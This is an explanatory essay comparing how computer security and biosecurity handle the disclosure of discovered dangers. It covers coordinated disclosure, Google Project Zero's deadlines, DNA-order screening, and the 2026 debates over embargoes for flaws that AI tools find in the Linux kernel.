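# Biosecurity Culture and Computer Security Culture on Disclosing Vulnerabilities

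## Two ways of handling a discovered danger

Computer security and biosecurity have different customs for deciding whom to tell about a newly discovered way to cause serious harm. In computer security, which protects software and the devices that run it, researchers usually report a weakness privately to whoever can repair it, allow time for the repair, and then publish what they found. In biosecurity, which aims to prevent the accidental or deliberate spread of dangerous organisms and toxins, many people prefer to stay silent about a threat that nobody can yet counter. This preference is strongest among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.

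In August 2023, Jeff Kaufman drew this contrast for Effective Altruism Forum readers in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*. Kaufman came from software engineering, had worked in biosecurity for about a year, and wrote for people making the same move, who were likely to find their new colleagues' silence strange "and potentially rotten".

The essay describes three habits that Kaufman considers good in computer security and bad in biosecurity. The first is openness. Researchers explain in detail how they found a flaw so that others can learn to find similar ones, and if they withhold the details at all, they do so for perhaps 90 days. The second is breaking things in order to fix them. A researcher tries to break into a new system by hand, and after succeeding, writes a program that does it in milliseconds, then publishes tools that search for such flaws automatically. The third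 is unrestrained curiosity. A researcher who notices a hint of a flaw investigates it as far as possible and ignores anyone who says "you don't need to know that". In biology, people with the same habits would search for ways to start a pandemic, demonstrate that they work, and teach strangers how to search for them.

Both fields study attacks in order to defend against them. Kendall Hoyt, who teaches at Dartmouth's medical school, pointed out in a 2017 essay for Slate that scientists must learn to grow a pathogen before they can develop a vaccine, much as researchers must learn to break into a computer system before they can defend it. Kaufman contrasts how freely people in each field look for such knowledge and what they do once they have it.

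### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from software, but a front-door lock can illustrate them. Suppose a popular lock springs open when someone jolts the handle in a certain way. That weakness is a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability more formally in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. The person who discovers the weakness is the finder, the lock's manufacturer is the vendor, and a redesigned cylinder is the fix. In software, the fix is usually a patch, a small update to the program.

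In coordinated disclosure, the neighbour writes to the manufacturer and waits until new cylinders are in the shops before telling the newspaper. In full disclosure, the neighbour posts a video of the trick the same evening, where both householders and burglars can see it. Under an embargo, the manufacturer warns a few locksmiths early, and they promise to say nothing until the new cylinders arrive. Kaufman later discussed the growing fragility of embargoes in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026).

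Full disclosure exposes people before they can protect themselves. But according to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, its defenders believe that customers who know the whole problem can defend themselves, choose other products and demand action, and that other researchers can check the finding. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) traces the practice to finders who got fed up with companies that ignored their reports or tried to hide the flaws. Much of the pressure that coordinated disclosure puts on vendors still comes from the possibility of full disclosure, since the details may be published anyway if a vendor misses the deadline.

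The corresponding term in biosecurity is information hazard. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a burglar can rob a family more easily if he knows where they keep their money and when they will be home. Bostrom distinguished several forms of hazard, including specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be hazardous even without details, because an imitator who sees that something is possible learns that the effort may succeed. Drawing attention to facts already in print can also be hazardous, because an adversary has many possible ways to cause harm, and public discussion of the most dangerous ones shortens the search.

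Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. His paper lists the harms of knowledge without weighing them against the benefits, so it does not by itself show that someone who discovers a danger should keep quiet. A detailed report of a software flaw is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, and computer security researchers publish such reports every day.

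### Why the customs differ

Kaufman traces most of the difference to what happens after people learn of a vulnerability. In software, the company can usually repair the product, and programmers who read about the flaw can avoid it in later programs. Users also have many fairly cheap ways to protect themselves, such as installing the update or switching off the affected feature. In biology, there is no vendor to repair the human body. A fix for one specific threat, such as a vaccine, can take years, a fully general fix may be impossible, and protecting people in the meantime could be enormously expensive.

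Computer security's own handbook contains the principle that leads biosecurity people to silence. CERT/CC cautions in it that telling the public about a problem without offering a specific remedy can give an adversary an advantage until a remedy is available. Some software vulnerabilities have no quick remedy. CERT/CC notes that fixing many internet-connected household and industrial devices may mean physically replacing the hardware, which will not happen quickly, if at all. Kaufman's three differences therefore describe typical cases in each field, and a flaw in a device that nobody can update is closer to the typical biological case.

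To explain this silence to programmers, Kaufman imagines a history in which computer security never developed. The Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988, never happened, and neither did the later worms Blaster and Samy. A few people independently discovered SQL injection, a way of slipping commands to a database through an ordinary web form, but kept it to themselves. Automation still went ahead, so this world has driverless cars, robot surgeons and simple software agents acting for their owners, all about as secure as the original Sendmail, an early program for delivering email. The programmers who wrote the code have moved on, and nobody remembers how any of it works. One person could cause immense destruction with serious effort, and this doesn't happen only because the people with the expertise have better things to do.

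If the three habits were introduced into that world, detailed write-ups and automatic attack tools would within weeks multiply the number of people able to do damage, while repairs to forgotten code would take years. Openness works in real computer security because vendors and wary programmers are ready to act on what researchers publish, and update systems can distribute the fixes. Without them, openness mostly helps attackers, and Kaufman thinks biology is in roughly that condition.

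The story also suggests an argument against silence that the essay doesn't address. Its imaginary world is fragile partly because the people who discovered SQL injection told nobody, so nobody learned to write safer code. Kaufman says elsewhere in the essay that disclosure helped build the norm that companies should fix their products promptly. If so, openness created some of the conditions that now make it safe, and a field that waits for those conditions before disclosing dangers may wait a long time. The thought experiment gives good reason not to publish attack methods when there are no defences, but no reason to delay building them. It also doesn't explain how anyone would organise that work without some discussion of what they are defending against.

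In the essay, Kaufman calls the situation sad, because biosecurity could move faster and people could set priorities more easily if everyone could talk about what worried them most. Kaufman still concludes that the level of caution "seems about right". That judgement comes from experience, and evidence to test it would be hard to gather. CERT/CC makes the same complaint about software, where data on how well silence works are scarce because the vulnerabilities in question are by definition hidden.

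In a closing note, Kaufman mentions a third culture, that of mainstream biology, which is more open than computer security. Its norms formed when the main threats were natural. A virologist who publishes the genome of a new influenza strain, with no private report or waiting period, is following them. This openness made sense then, because natural threats cannot use public knowledge to cause harm. Kaufman considers the norms a very poor fit for a time when people might cause harm deliberately. The cautious habits in the essay thus belong to one part of biosecurity, made up of effective altruists and others with a similar worldview, who work alongside a much larger profession that publishes by default.

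### Who should see the list of dangerous sequences?

Commenters on Kaufman's essay soon raised the practical case of DNA-order screening. Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies, and a company can compare each order with a database of hazardous sequences to keep customers from obtaining the material for a pandemic pathogen. Someone has to decide who can read that database. A commenter writing as slg observed that if researchers identified a new pathogen likely to cause a pandemic, most people would want its sequence in the database, and some also wanted the database to be public. The commenter thought a public entry could be a serious information hazard, especially if it included notes on exactly how the sequence is dangerous.

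As an example of the public view, slg linked to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019), written by two people at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience. Another commenter, jtm, objected that the paper also discusses access for DNA providers only, a far smaller group, and slg dropped the reference. The paper supports slg's original reading, however. The passage jtm quoted does say that the database must be available to providers at home and abroad, but Diggans and Leproust go on to argue against limiting access to companies and others with a "need to know", because a limit shrinks the pool of people who can work on predicting which sequences are harmful. They conclude that the value of "public dissemination" far outweighs any added potential for misuse.

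They model their proposal on computer security's public catalogues of known software vulnerabilities, which defenders use to build detection systems and programmers use to avoid old mistakes. They concede that patching software is far easier and cheaper than protecting people with vaccines, but answer that a flat list of genes is not a recipe. That reply is weaker than it looks, because their database would also record how each sequence causes disease and the contexts in which it can do harm, which is close to the annotation that worried slg. They don't estimate the benefit or the risk, so their conclusion, like Kaufman's opposite one, rests on judgement.

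Elsewhere in the paper, Diggans and Leproust borrow from computer security in a way that is easier to accept. They urge DNA companies to hire skilled outsiders to try to get past their screening, and they suggest rewards for people who report weaknesses in it. This applies Kaufman's second habit, breaking things to fix them, to biosecurity. It makes sense there because screening software, unlike the pathogens on the list, has a vendor who can repair it.

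A more limited form of public database already exists. The Common Mechanism, a shared screening tool, relies on protein sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. Other public databases already list these sequences, so *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the paper that describes the tool, rates the information hazard of releasing its database as minimal. Some attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense, remains because gathering scattered facts into one list saves a reader some searching. Such a database also does little for slg's original case, a newly identified pathogen that appears on no public list.

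Kaufman's preferred answer was a database that people can search without being able to read it. SecureDNA, a system built by an international group of biologists and cryptographers, works this way. The machine that submits a customer's order for screening sends it in a form that does not reveal its contents, and never receives the list of hazards. Screening takes little computing power. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) reports that a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, screened more than 100 DNA letters a second.

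A patient attacker could in theory reconstruct such a register by querying every possible entry. SecureDNA counters this by limiting the number of queries from each machine. The number of possible sequences is more than a billion times the number of queries that its designers expect from all the world's DNA synthesis ten years on, so even a very large number of queries should reveal only a tiny fraction of the register. The system has had ordinary software flaws, and an outside review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), found weaknesses in the design of its protocols.

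Benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it, make the choice between these options more pressing. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, drew on more than 30 interviews and warned that without oversight the devices could help bad actors obtain pathogen or toxin DNA (NTI 2023). Kaufman saw three ways to screen on such a machine. The manufacturer could store the database on every device, which would give thieves many more chances to extract it. The device could send out each requested sequence in readable form, which jtm thought undesirable and probably unworkable. Or it could use something like SecureDNA, although jtm expected some customers to insist on machines with no outside connection.

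Another commenter, CronoDAS, doubted that any design would stop an owner who could alter the hardware, least of all a hostile government. Kaufman replied that screening need not stop everyone, because if misuse requires taking the machine apart, fewer people will manage it and a colleague is more likely to notice. An international standard exists for screening DNA orders, but one for benchtop devices is still under development, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an April 2026 review of the law.

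### A bug or a pathogen?

People who build and test AI models now also have to decide whether to disclose the dangers they find. A model may have a dangerous capability, meaning that it could help someone cause serious harm, such as by giving a novice competent guidance on making a weapon. In some respects this resembles a software bug. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can retrain it or block certain answers, and the change reaches every user at once, which few software vendors can achieve with a fix.

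Other features of AI look more like biology. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Even when a developer can change its own model, another company's model may soon acquire the same ability, and the harm may fall on something nobody can repair in 90 days, such as the human immune system.

Sometimes it is hard even to identify the vendor. CERT/CC ran into this problem when it issued a notice about classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Specially crafted inputs can make all such classifiers misclassify. The inventors of the method had not deployed the affected products, and there was no way to list everyone who had. Coordinated disclosure begins with a private message to the party who can repair the problem,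 but in this situation a finder has no obvious party to contact. This raises the question of whether a dangerous capability is more like a software bug, which somebody can be asked to remove, or a pathogen, which the rest of the world has to learn to withstand.

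## Google Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

A private report about a software flaw is useful only if the vendor acts on it, and for years many vendors did not. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Bruce Schneier writes that people who found flaws sent the details to software companies, which ignored them and trusted that nobody else would notice. Some companies threatened to sue anyone who went public. Finders then tried announcing that a flaw existed without giving the details, and companies dismissed such flaws as "theoretical" until a criminal used one. In his account, companies began fixing flaws only once finders published the full details.

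Schneier, a security expert, explained this behaviour by the companies' incentives. A flaw mostly hurts the people who use the software, so its maker has little reason to pay for a repair. Bad publicity hurts the company, and the quickest way to end it is to release a patch. Keeping flaws secret removes that pressure, and Schneier doubted that it kept attackers away, since they were good at finding flaws on their own. By 2007, people who found flaws normally gave companies a head start before publishing, and Schneier approved of this as long as full disclosure remained a threat.

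Vendors had their own evidence. Scott Culp, who managed the Microsoft team that handles reports of security flaws, wrote *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) after a year in which five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had spread worldwide. Each worm used a flaw for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions for attacking it, and in some cases the worm's author had copied the published code and file names. Culp argued that administrators didn't need those instructions, because they could install a patch without knowing how the attack worked.

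The copied code is good evidence that publication helped the worms' authors, but weaker evidence against disclosing a flaw before a fix exists. As Culp acknowledged, vendors had patched these flaws long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier, but few people had installed the patches. The worms showed how dangerous a ready-made attack can be when users are slow to update.

Mark Miller, who later directed the same Microsoft team, objected on different grounds in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Protects Users* (2007). Once details are public, attacks can follow within days or hours, so the vendor has to hurry. A hurried team may repair the reported flaw but miss a similar one in the surrounding code, or release a patch that breaks something else.

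Miller's term for private reporting, "responsible disclosure", implied that anyone who disclosed differently was irresponsible. Microsoft dropped it in 2010. Katie Moussouris, then at the company, proposed the word "coordinated" in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), and accepted that some details might have to be published before a patch if attacks had already begun. Finder and vendor were still supposed to agree on a timetable case by case. The same week, according to Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures Microsoft urges*, Google called for a hard deadline of 60 days. Both companies wanted finders to go to the vendor first, but they disagreed about who should decide how long finders had to wait before publishing.

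### From report to patch

Most coordinated disclosures roughly follow the steps in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The finder first sends the vendor a private description of the flaw, and even this can be hard. In 2015 a researcher discovered that starting two identical transfers between Starbucks gift cards at the same moment could credit the money twice. Customer support could not reach the technical staff, and an email to the company's security address went unanswered for five weeks. According to Schneier, the researcher got the flaw fixed in about ten days by searching for someone who cared, and then received a call from an employee who spoke of "fraud" and "malicious actions". Schneier expected companies new to software security to repeat the mistakes the computer industry had made years earlier.

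The vendor confirms a report by reproducing the flaw on each supported version of the product. It also checks nearby code for related mistakes. It then rates the flaw's severity, often on a standard scale from 0 to 10 called CVSS, to decide which reports to deal with first.

Programmers write a fix and test it. They can quickly check that it corrects a simple flaw, but making sure that it doesn't disrupt other programs may take much longer. Microsoft pointed out that a failure rate of even 1% in testing could affect millions of customers. The vendor may also send the proposed fix to the finder, who can check whether it works.

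Ideally, the vendor releases the patch and publishes an advisory on the same day. The advisory lists the affected products and describes what an attacker could do and how users can protect themselves. It usually includes a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. The finder may publish a fuller account then or later. Users remain exposed until they install the patch, which for a large organisation can mean updating thousands of machines.

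Two international standards cover the vendor's part of this work. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) covers how to receive reports and publish information about fixes. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers the internal work of investigating reports and repairing the product. Receiving reports does little good if nobody is ready to deal with them, but Moussouris, who co-wrote the standards, argues in Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026) that most organisations have neglected the internal work for decades.

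### Many vendors, or one that doesn't answer

A finder who cannot reach the vendor, or whose flaw affects many products, can ask a coordinator for help. CERT/CC first checks the report, and may decline it if the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish after an embargo, typically 45 days from the first attempt at contact. It also helps warn downstream vendors, the companies that build the affected code into their own products, and tries to get them the patch before publication. If the original vendor never replies, CERT/CC still tries to alert the downstream vendors, sends the original vendor a reminder and publishes. A finder who fears retaliation can ask a coordinator to pass on the report anonymously, according to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

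CERT/CC announced the 45-day limit in October 2000, and it applies whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends disclosing unpatched flaws by noting that people routinely discover and publish flaws before vendors have had a fair chance to repair them, often with working attacks. In CERT/CC's experience, finders who see no orderly route to disclosure often feel they have to publish to force the vendor to act. This is a strong reason for a deadline where many people are looking for the same flaws, but a weaker one where a danger is hard to find and few people are looking.

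Deciding whom to warn early is awkward. CERT/CC generally tells people whom it trusts and who can contribute to a solution, and sometimes the operators of critical infrastructure. The choice mattered in the case of Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in OpenSSL, encryption software used by half a million websites. Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported it on April 1, and researchers at the company Codenomicon found it independently two days later. Some larger companies were quietly warned and could repair their systems before the public announcement on April 7. Schneier wrote that attackers began using the flaw within minutes of the announcement, when everyone else was only starting to respond. A longer embargo could not have completed the repair, because websites also had to replace their encryption keys and users had to change their passwords, which they could not do while the flaw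 was secret.

### A deadline set in advance

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when a flaw became public. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for serious flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. The team gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public.

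Project Zero tells the vendor in each report that it will publish the details at the deadline if no fix is available. A vendor therefore gains nothing by stalling, and the researchers don't have to judge whether each request for more time is reasonable. If a vendor says it won't issue a patch, Project Zero stops treating the bug as a security matter and publishes the details with its assessment of the vendor's response.

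Project Zero says that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It also understands that some companies fixed the bugs it reported before bugs reported without a deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying fixes for bugs that others found.

In January 2015 Google published a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt less like principle than "a 'gotcha'", and that customers might suffer as a result. A deadline that never moves is easier to take seriously, but publishing early could do little to hurry a patch that Microsoft had already scheduled. From February 2015 Project Zero allowed vendors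 up to 14 more days if they committed to releasing a fix in that time.

The team kept adjusting the rule. In 2020 it tried publishing every report on day 90, even if the patch came early, so vendors who wanted to give users time to install a patch had to finish it sooner. In 2021, Tim Willis of Project Zero reported that vendors had not become noticeably faster and still worried about details coming out before most users had updated. Under the "90+30" policy of 2021, vendors had 90 days to produce a patch, and users then had 30 days to install it before the details were published. Publication could therefore come before or after day 90, depending on when the patch arrived.

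| When the vendor releases the patch | Details published under the 2020 rule | Details published under "90+30" |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Day 89 | Day 90 | Day 119 |
| Day 100, with an agreed extension | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| No patch by day 90 and no extension | Day 90 | Day 90 |

If attackers were already using a flaw, the vendor had only seven days to fix it. Willis conceded that the extra 30 days for ordinary flaws would make some defensive work harder, because defenders use the technical details to test patches and write programs that detect attacks. He expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but "90+30" lasted until November 2026, when Silvanovich announced a move to shorter deadlines in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026).

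A patch can also be delayed when the maker of a component has a fix ready but the companies that use the component in their products have yet to pass it on to users. Willis (2025) called this delay the "upstream patch gap". Since July 2025 Project Zero has tried to shorten it by announcing, within a week of each report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, while withholding the technical details. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), even Schneier, a long-standing advocate of openness, had "mixed feelings" about the change.

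Of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero had counted under the 90-day rule by July 29, 2025, vendors fixed 95.5% in time, including those patched during the 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 95 with no patch available. Of the 1,927 flaws counted since the extension became available in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The totals imply that vendors missed the deadline for 35 of the 204 earlier flaws, or about 17%. Vendors have therefore taken longer than 90 days almost as often since the change as before it, and most of the improvement in the success rate comes from the extra two weeks.

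Project Zero argues that attackers gain little from the few flaws it publishes without a patch. Breaking into a device often requires a chain of several flaws, and a report typically describes only one. An attacker skilled enough to supply the rest could usually have built a similar attack without the report. The team acknowledges that some attackers wait for flaws that need little further work, and its argument is much weaker for such flaws. The argument would not cover a report that supplied the only difficult step in an attack.

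### Faster patches and earlier attacks

Project Zero's figures cannot show what the same vendors would have done without a deadline. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to estimate how publishing a flaw affects how long a vendor takes to patch it. They found that disclosure made vendors that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

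A simple comparison can make public disclosure appear to slow patching. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted data the researchers had released for 2001 to 2003 and found that vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner than public ones. The suggested explanation was that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors repair dangerous flaws first, so the plot mixes the effects of secrecy and severity.

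After a rough adjustment for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that private reporting lengthened the wait by about 35%. Its published output doesn't support that conclusion, because in the kind of statistical model it used, a positive figure for private reporting means that patches come sooner. The model also explained little of the variation. The analysis is a useful warning about simple comparisons, but it neither confirms nor refutes the 2010 estimate.

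Publishing flaws to get faster patches could do more harm than good if it also brought many more attacks. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compares attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and flaws with a patch. On average, patched flaws attracted the most attacks, and attacks jumped when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw. This is probably because a patch shows attackers which part of the program has changed. Google Project Zero has likewise seen attackers study patches and quickly work out details that a vendor tried to withhold. Releasing a fix therefore also discloses the flaw, and people who update late are exposed even if the finder publishes nothing.

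*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full disclosure with more limited forms. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. According to a summary from Temple University, full disclosure shifted attacks to earlier in the life of the flaw without changing their total volume. The shift is still harmful because early attacks are more likely to arrive before users have installed a patch.

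Microsoft made a stronger claim for secrecy in 2015, saying that attackers exploited almost no privately reported flaws before a fix was available. It gave no figures, and attacks on secret flaws are hard to count.

On balance, this evidence supports a period of secrecy with an end date. Publication seems to hurry vendors, but immediate publication helps attackers before a patch is available. The case for 90 days in particular is much less certain. The patching data come from the early 2000s, and these studies compared kinds of disclosure, not deadlines of different lengths.

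### Spectre and Meltdown

The 90-day limit assumes a competent vendor can produce a fix in about three months. Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws in processors, did not fit that assumption. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and carries them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its short-term memory. A malicious program can use those traces to work out data it should never see, such as another program's passwords.

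Project Zero reported the flaws to chip makers in June 2017. Nobody could rebuild the processors already in use, so chip makers and the developers of operating systems and web browsers had to write software defences, some of which slowed computers down. Project Zero let its usual 90-day deadline pass and published in January 2018, 216 days after reporting the flaws.

Such exceptions are rare. Google Project Zero lists ten in 2,103 cases, including four flaws in Exynos modems that allowed attacks over the internet. It waited between 136 and 174 days to disclose those flaws. It hasn't exempted hardware in general, because it believes deadlines have pushed hardware companies to invest more in security. But Silvanovich confirmed in 2026 that the team would still make occasional exceptions like the one for Spectre and Meltdown.

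People in computer security also keep flaws secret for longer when a fix is slow. But during those 216 days, the companies that knew about the flaws were building defences, and the finders still intended to publish. CERT/CC's policy allows more time when a fix requires difficult changes, such as to a technical standard or the core of an operating system, but CERT/CC also says it will probably publish sooner when a threat is especially serious. A new pathogen could be both especially serious and very slow to counter, and the policy does not specify which consideration should then prevail.

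## Software flaws found by AI in 2026 and the shrinking deadline

Keeping a software flaw secret during a repair protects users only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. It also helps if attackers can't learn how the flaw works from the published fix. Neither was ever certain, but AI tools made both much harder to count on in 2026.

### How often a second person finds the flaw

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined records of more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had been rediscovered, meaning that two different parties had reported the same flaw. The rates ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates of rediscovery had ranged from 1% to 9%. The 2017 figures come from a corrected edition, which removed some duplicates that Google's automatic testing software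 had generated or that one person had filed more than once. This slightly lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox.

More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This implies that someone else found roughly one in 15 Chrome flaws and one in eight Android flaws within that month.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, reported a much lower figure. Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 attacks, gathered between 2002 and 2016, that used flaws unknown to the vendor. They measured the share of these flaws that other people had since found and made public. The median was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year, though it reached 40% when they treated all 14 years as one period. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. Ablon and Bogart suggest that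 people who build attacks for private use look for different flaws and use different methods from people who report what they find.

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days looked very safe on RAND's figures and fairly safe on the browser and phone figures. Both sets of figures probably understate how often a second party finds the same flaw, because neither study could count finders who told nobody. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, a post on the blog Rants of a deranged squirrel by a longtime observer of software flaws, makes the same point about a Windows flaw from 2009. At least six parties discovered it independently, and others may have found it and kept it for their own use.

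### Dirty Frag

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. On April 29, 2026, a working attack on a kernel flaw called Copy Fail became public. According to The Record, the security firm Theori had found the flaw with the help of its own AI tools, which also found more flaws in the same area. By May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers were using.

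The researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw at once that the repairs for Copy Fail didn't go far enough. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), on April 29 and 30 Kim privately reported two related flaws to the kernel's maintainers, the programmers responsible for its code, and sent patches to a public mailing list for developers. An attacker with an ordinary user account could combine the two flaws, together known as Dirty Frag, to take full control of a machine on most versions of Linux. Nine hours after Kim reported one of the flaws, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported it.

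Kernel developers usually fix such flaws in public without pointing out that the fixes matter for security. Anyone can read the new code, but it arrives among many routine changes. The fix for one of Kim's flaws went into a public copy of the kernel on May 5. Brad Spengler, a security researcher, then said publicly that the change looked like another Copy Fail. A programmer known as SiCk read the change, worked out what it fixed, and published a working attack on May 7.

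That same day Kim had sent the details to a private list for distributors, the companies and projects that package Linux for users, under an embargo until May 12. The embargo lasted less than a day. Kim published everything with the distributors' agreement, although one of the two flaws still had no patch and users of Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributions had no fixes to install. By May 11 Microsoft was seeing a small number of attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

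Many people assumed that someone on the private list had leaked the details. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, denied this, explained that the public fix had revealed enough, and apologised to Kim. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," SiCk told iTNews in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, thanked SiCk for correcting the record and added that the episode shows how quickly people now get from a fix to an attack.

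The hurried repair also went wrong. The May 5 patch accidentally opened a new flaw, which existed for about nine days, according to a message from Kim quoted in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026). A later patch addressed four publicly disclosed variants of that flaw, at least three of them dated May 13 or 14. An engineer had found one of the variants with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, according to Openwall (2026).

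Dirty Frag is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. SiCk told iTNews that AI played no part in the discovery, and Kim and Chen may have reported at nearly the same time just because so many researchers were looking at that part of the kernel after Copy Fail. Public fixes had also spoiled embargoes before. Rants of a deranged squirrel lists several cases, including one during the Spectre and Meltdown embargo, when a vendor quietly put its fixes in a public repository and hoped nobody would recognise them.

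In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, written the day after the embargo collapsed, Kaufman argues that AI makes these old weaknesses much worse. The two cultures are coordinated disclosure and the kernel developers' habit of fixing flaws quietly. Quiet fixes work only if nobody looks closely, but so many security fixes now appear that reading every change is more worthwhile, and an AI model can do it cheaply. Long embargoes depend on nobody else finding the flaw, which is less likely when many groups are scanning the same software with AI.

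Kaufman showed three models the fix that SiCk had used, and all three recognised it as a security patch. When they were shown only the changed lines of code, without the description, one was sure it was a security patch, one thought it probable and one thought it improbable. Kaufman ran each test once and had no control group, so the result shows that such screening is possible but not how many false alarms it would raise.

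Kaufman thinks very short embargoes are best, and that they should get shorter over time. A long embargo can make a flaw seem less urgent than it is, and it keeps out people who could help fix it. AI can also speed up the work, so an embargo of a few days, once too short to be useful, may now be long enough to prepare a fix.

### The kernel's rule for bugs found with AI

Some maintainers were even ready to give up embargoes for these flaws altogether. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, raised the idea in late April on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Stanley's projects were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models, and Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws. Stanley also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a secret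 flaw might surface in another user's session. The developer Greg Dahlman doubted this, iTNews reports, because these embargoes last 14 days at most, far less time than it takes to train a new model.

On May 6 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed that kernel developers treat any security bug found with AI as public. Torvalds argued that a bug someone can find with more or less standard tools isn't secret, and that handling it in private only makes it harder to fix. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that this was "only 99.9% true". Duplicate reports had increased sharply, with up to three of the same bug within two days. But Tarreau had found from using such tools that skill and luck still mattered, so a person who had guided the model through difficult work might be the only one who knew about a bug. Tarreau wanted an exception for those cases but couldn't think how to word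 it, since most reporters believed they had done something exceptional.

The rule the developers adopted has no such exception. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to find these bugs at once, often on the same day. Reporters describe the bug openly but don't publish the reproducer, the code that triggers it. They mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. The developers release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. For other bugs, they may hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to allow for testing and large rollouts.

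This compromise between full disclosure and an embargo resembles tiered access, in which everyone gets a summary and only trusted people get the dangerous details. Its weak point is that withholding the reproducer may not stop attackers, because a model that can find the bug from the code alone may well be able to write the attack from a public description.

Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected to the proposal while the developers were still discussing it. Peisach argued that even when anyone could find a bug, few people have, and announcing it tells many more people about it. Peisach compared such a bug to a needle in a haystack, which someone still has to look for, and asked whether the policy could at least be temporary.

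A similar argument took place on oss-security in May. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, sent from a company's sales address, ROI AI (2026) called public reports careless because they put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. It described using language models to search public discussions for engineers who explain flaws in their own software. The company had also seen little evidence of duplicates, as nobody had called any of the dozen or so reports it sent to one large project a duplicate.

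Jacob Bachmeyer answered that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without replying, so silence proved nothing. Bachmeyer's main point was that the outcome depends on who finds the flaw second. A friendly finder sends the maintainers a duplicate report, but a hostile one begins attacks while the maintainers are still guarding the secret. Keeping the secret also takes work, which can delay the patch.

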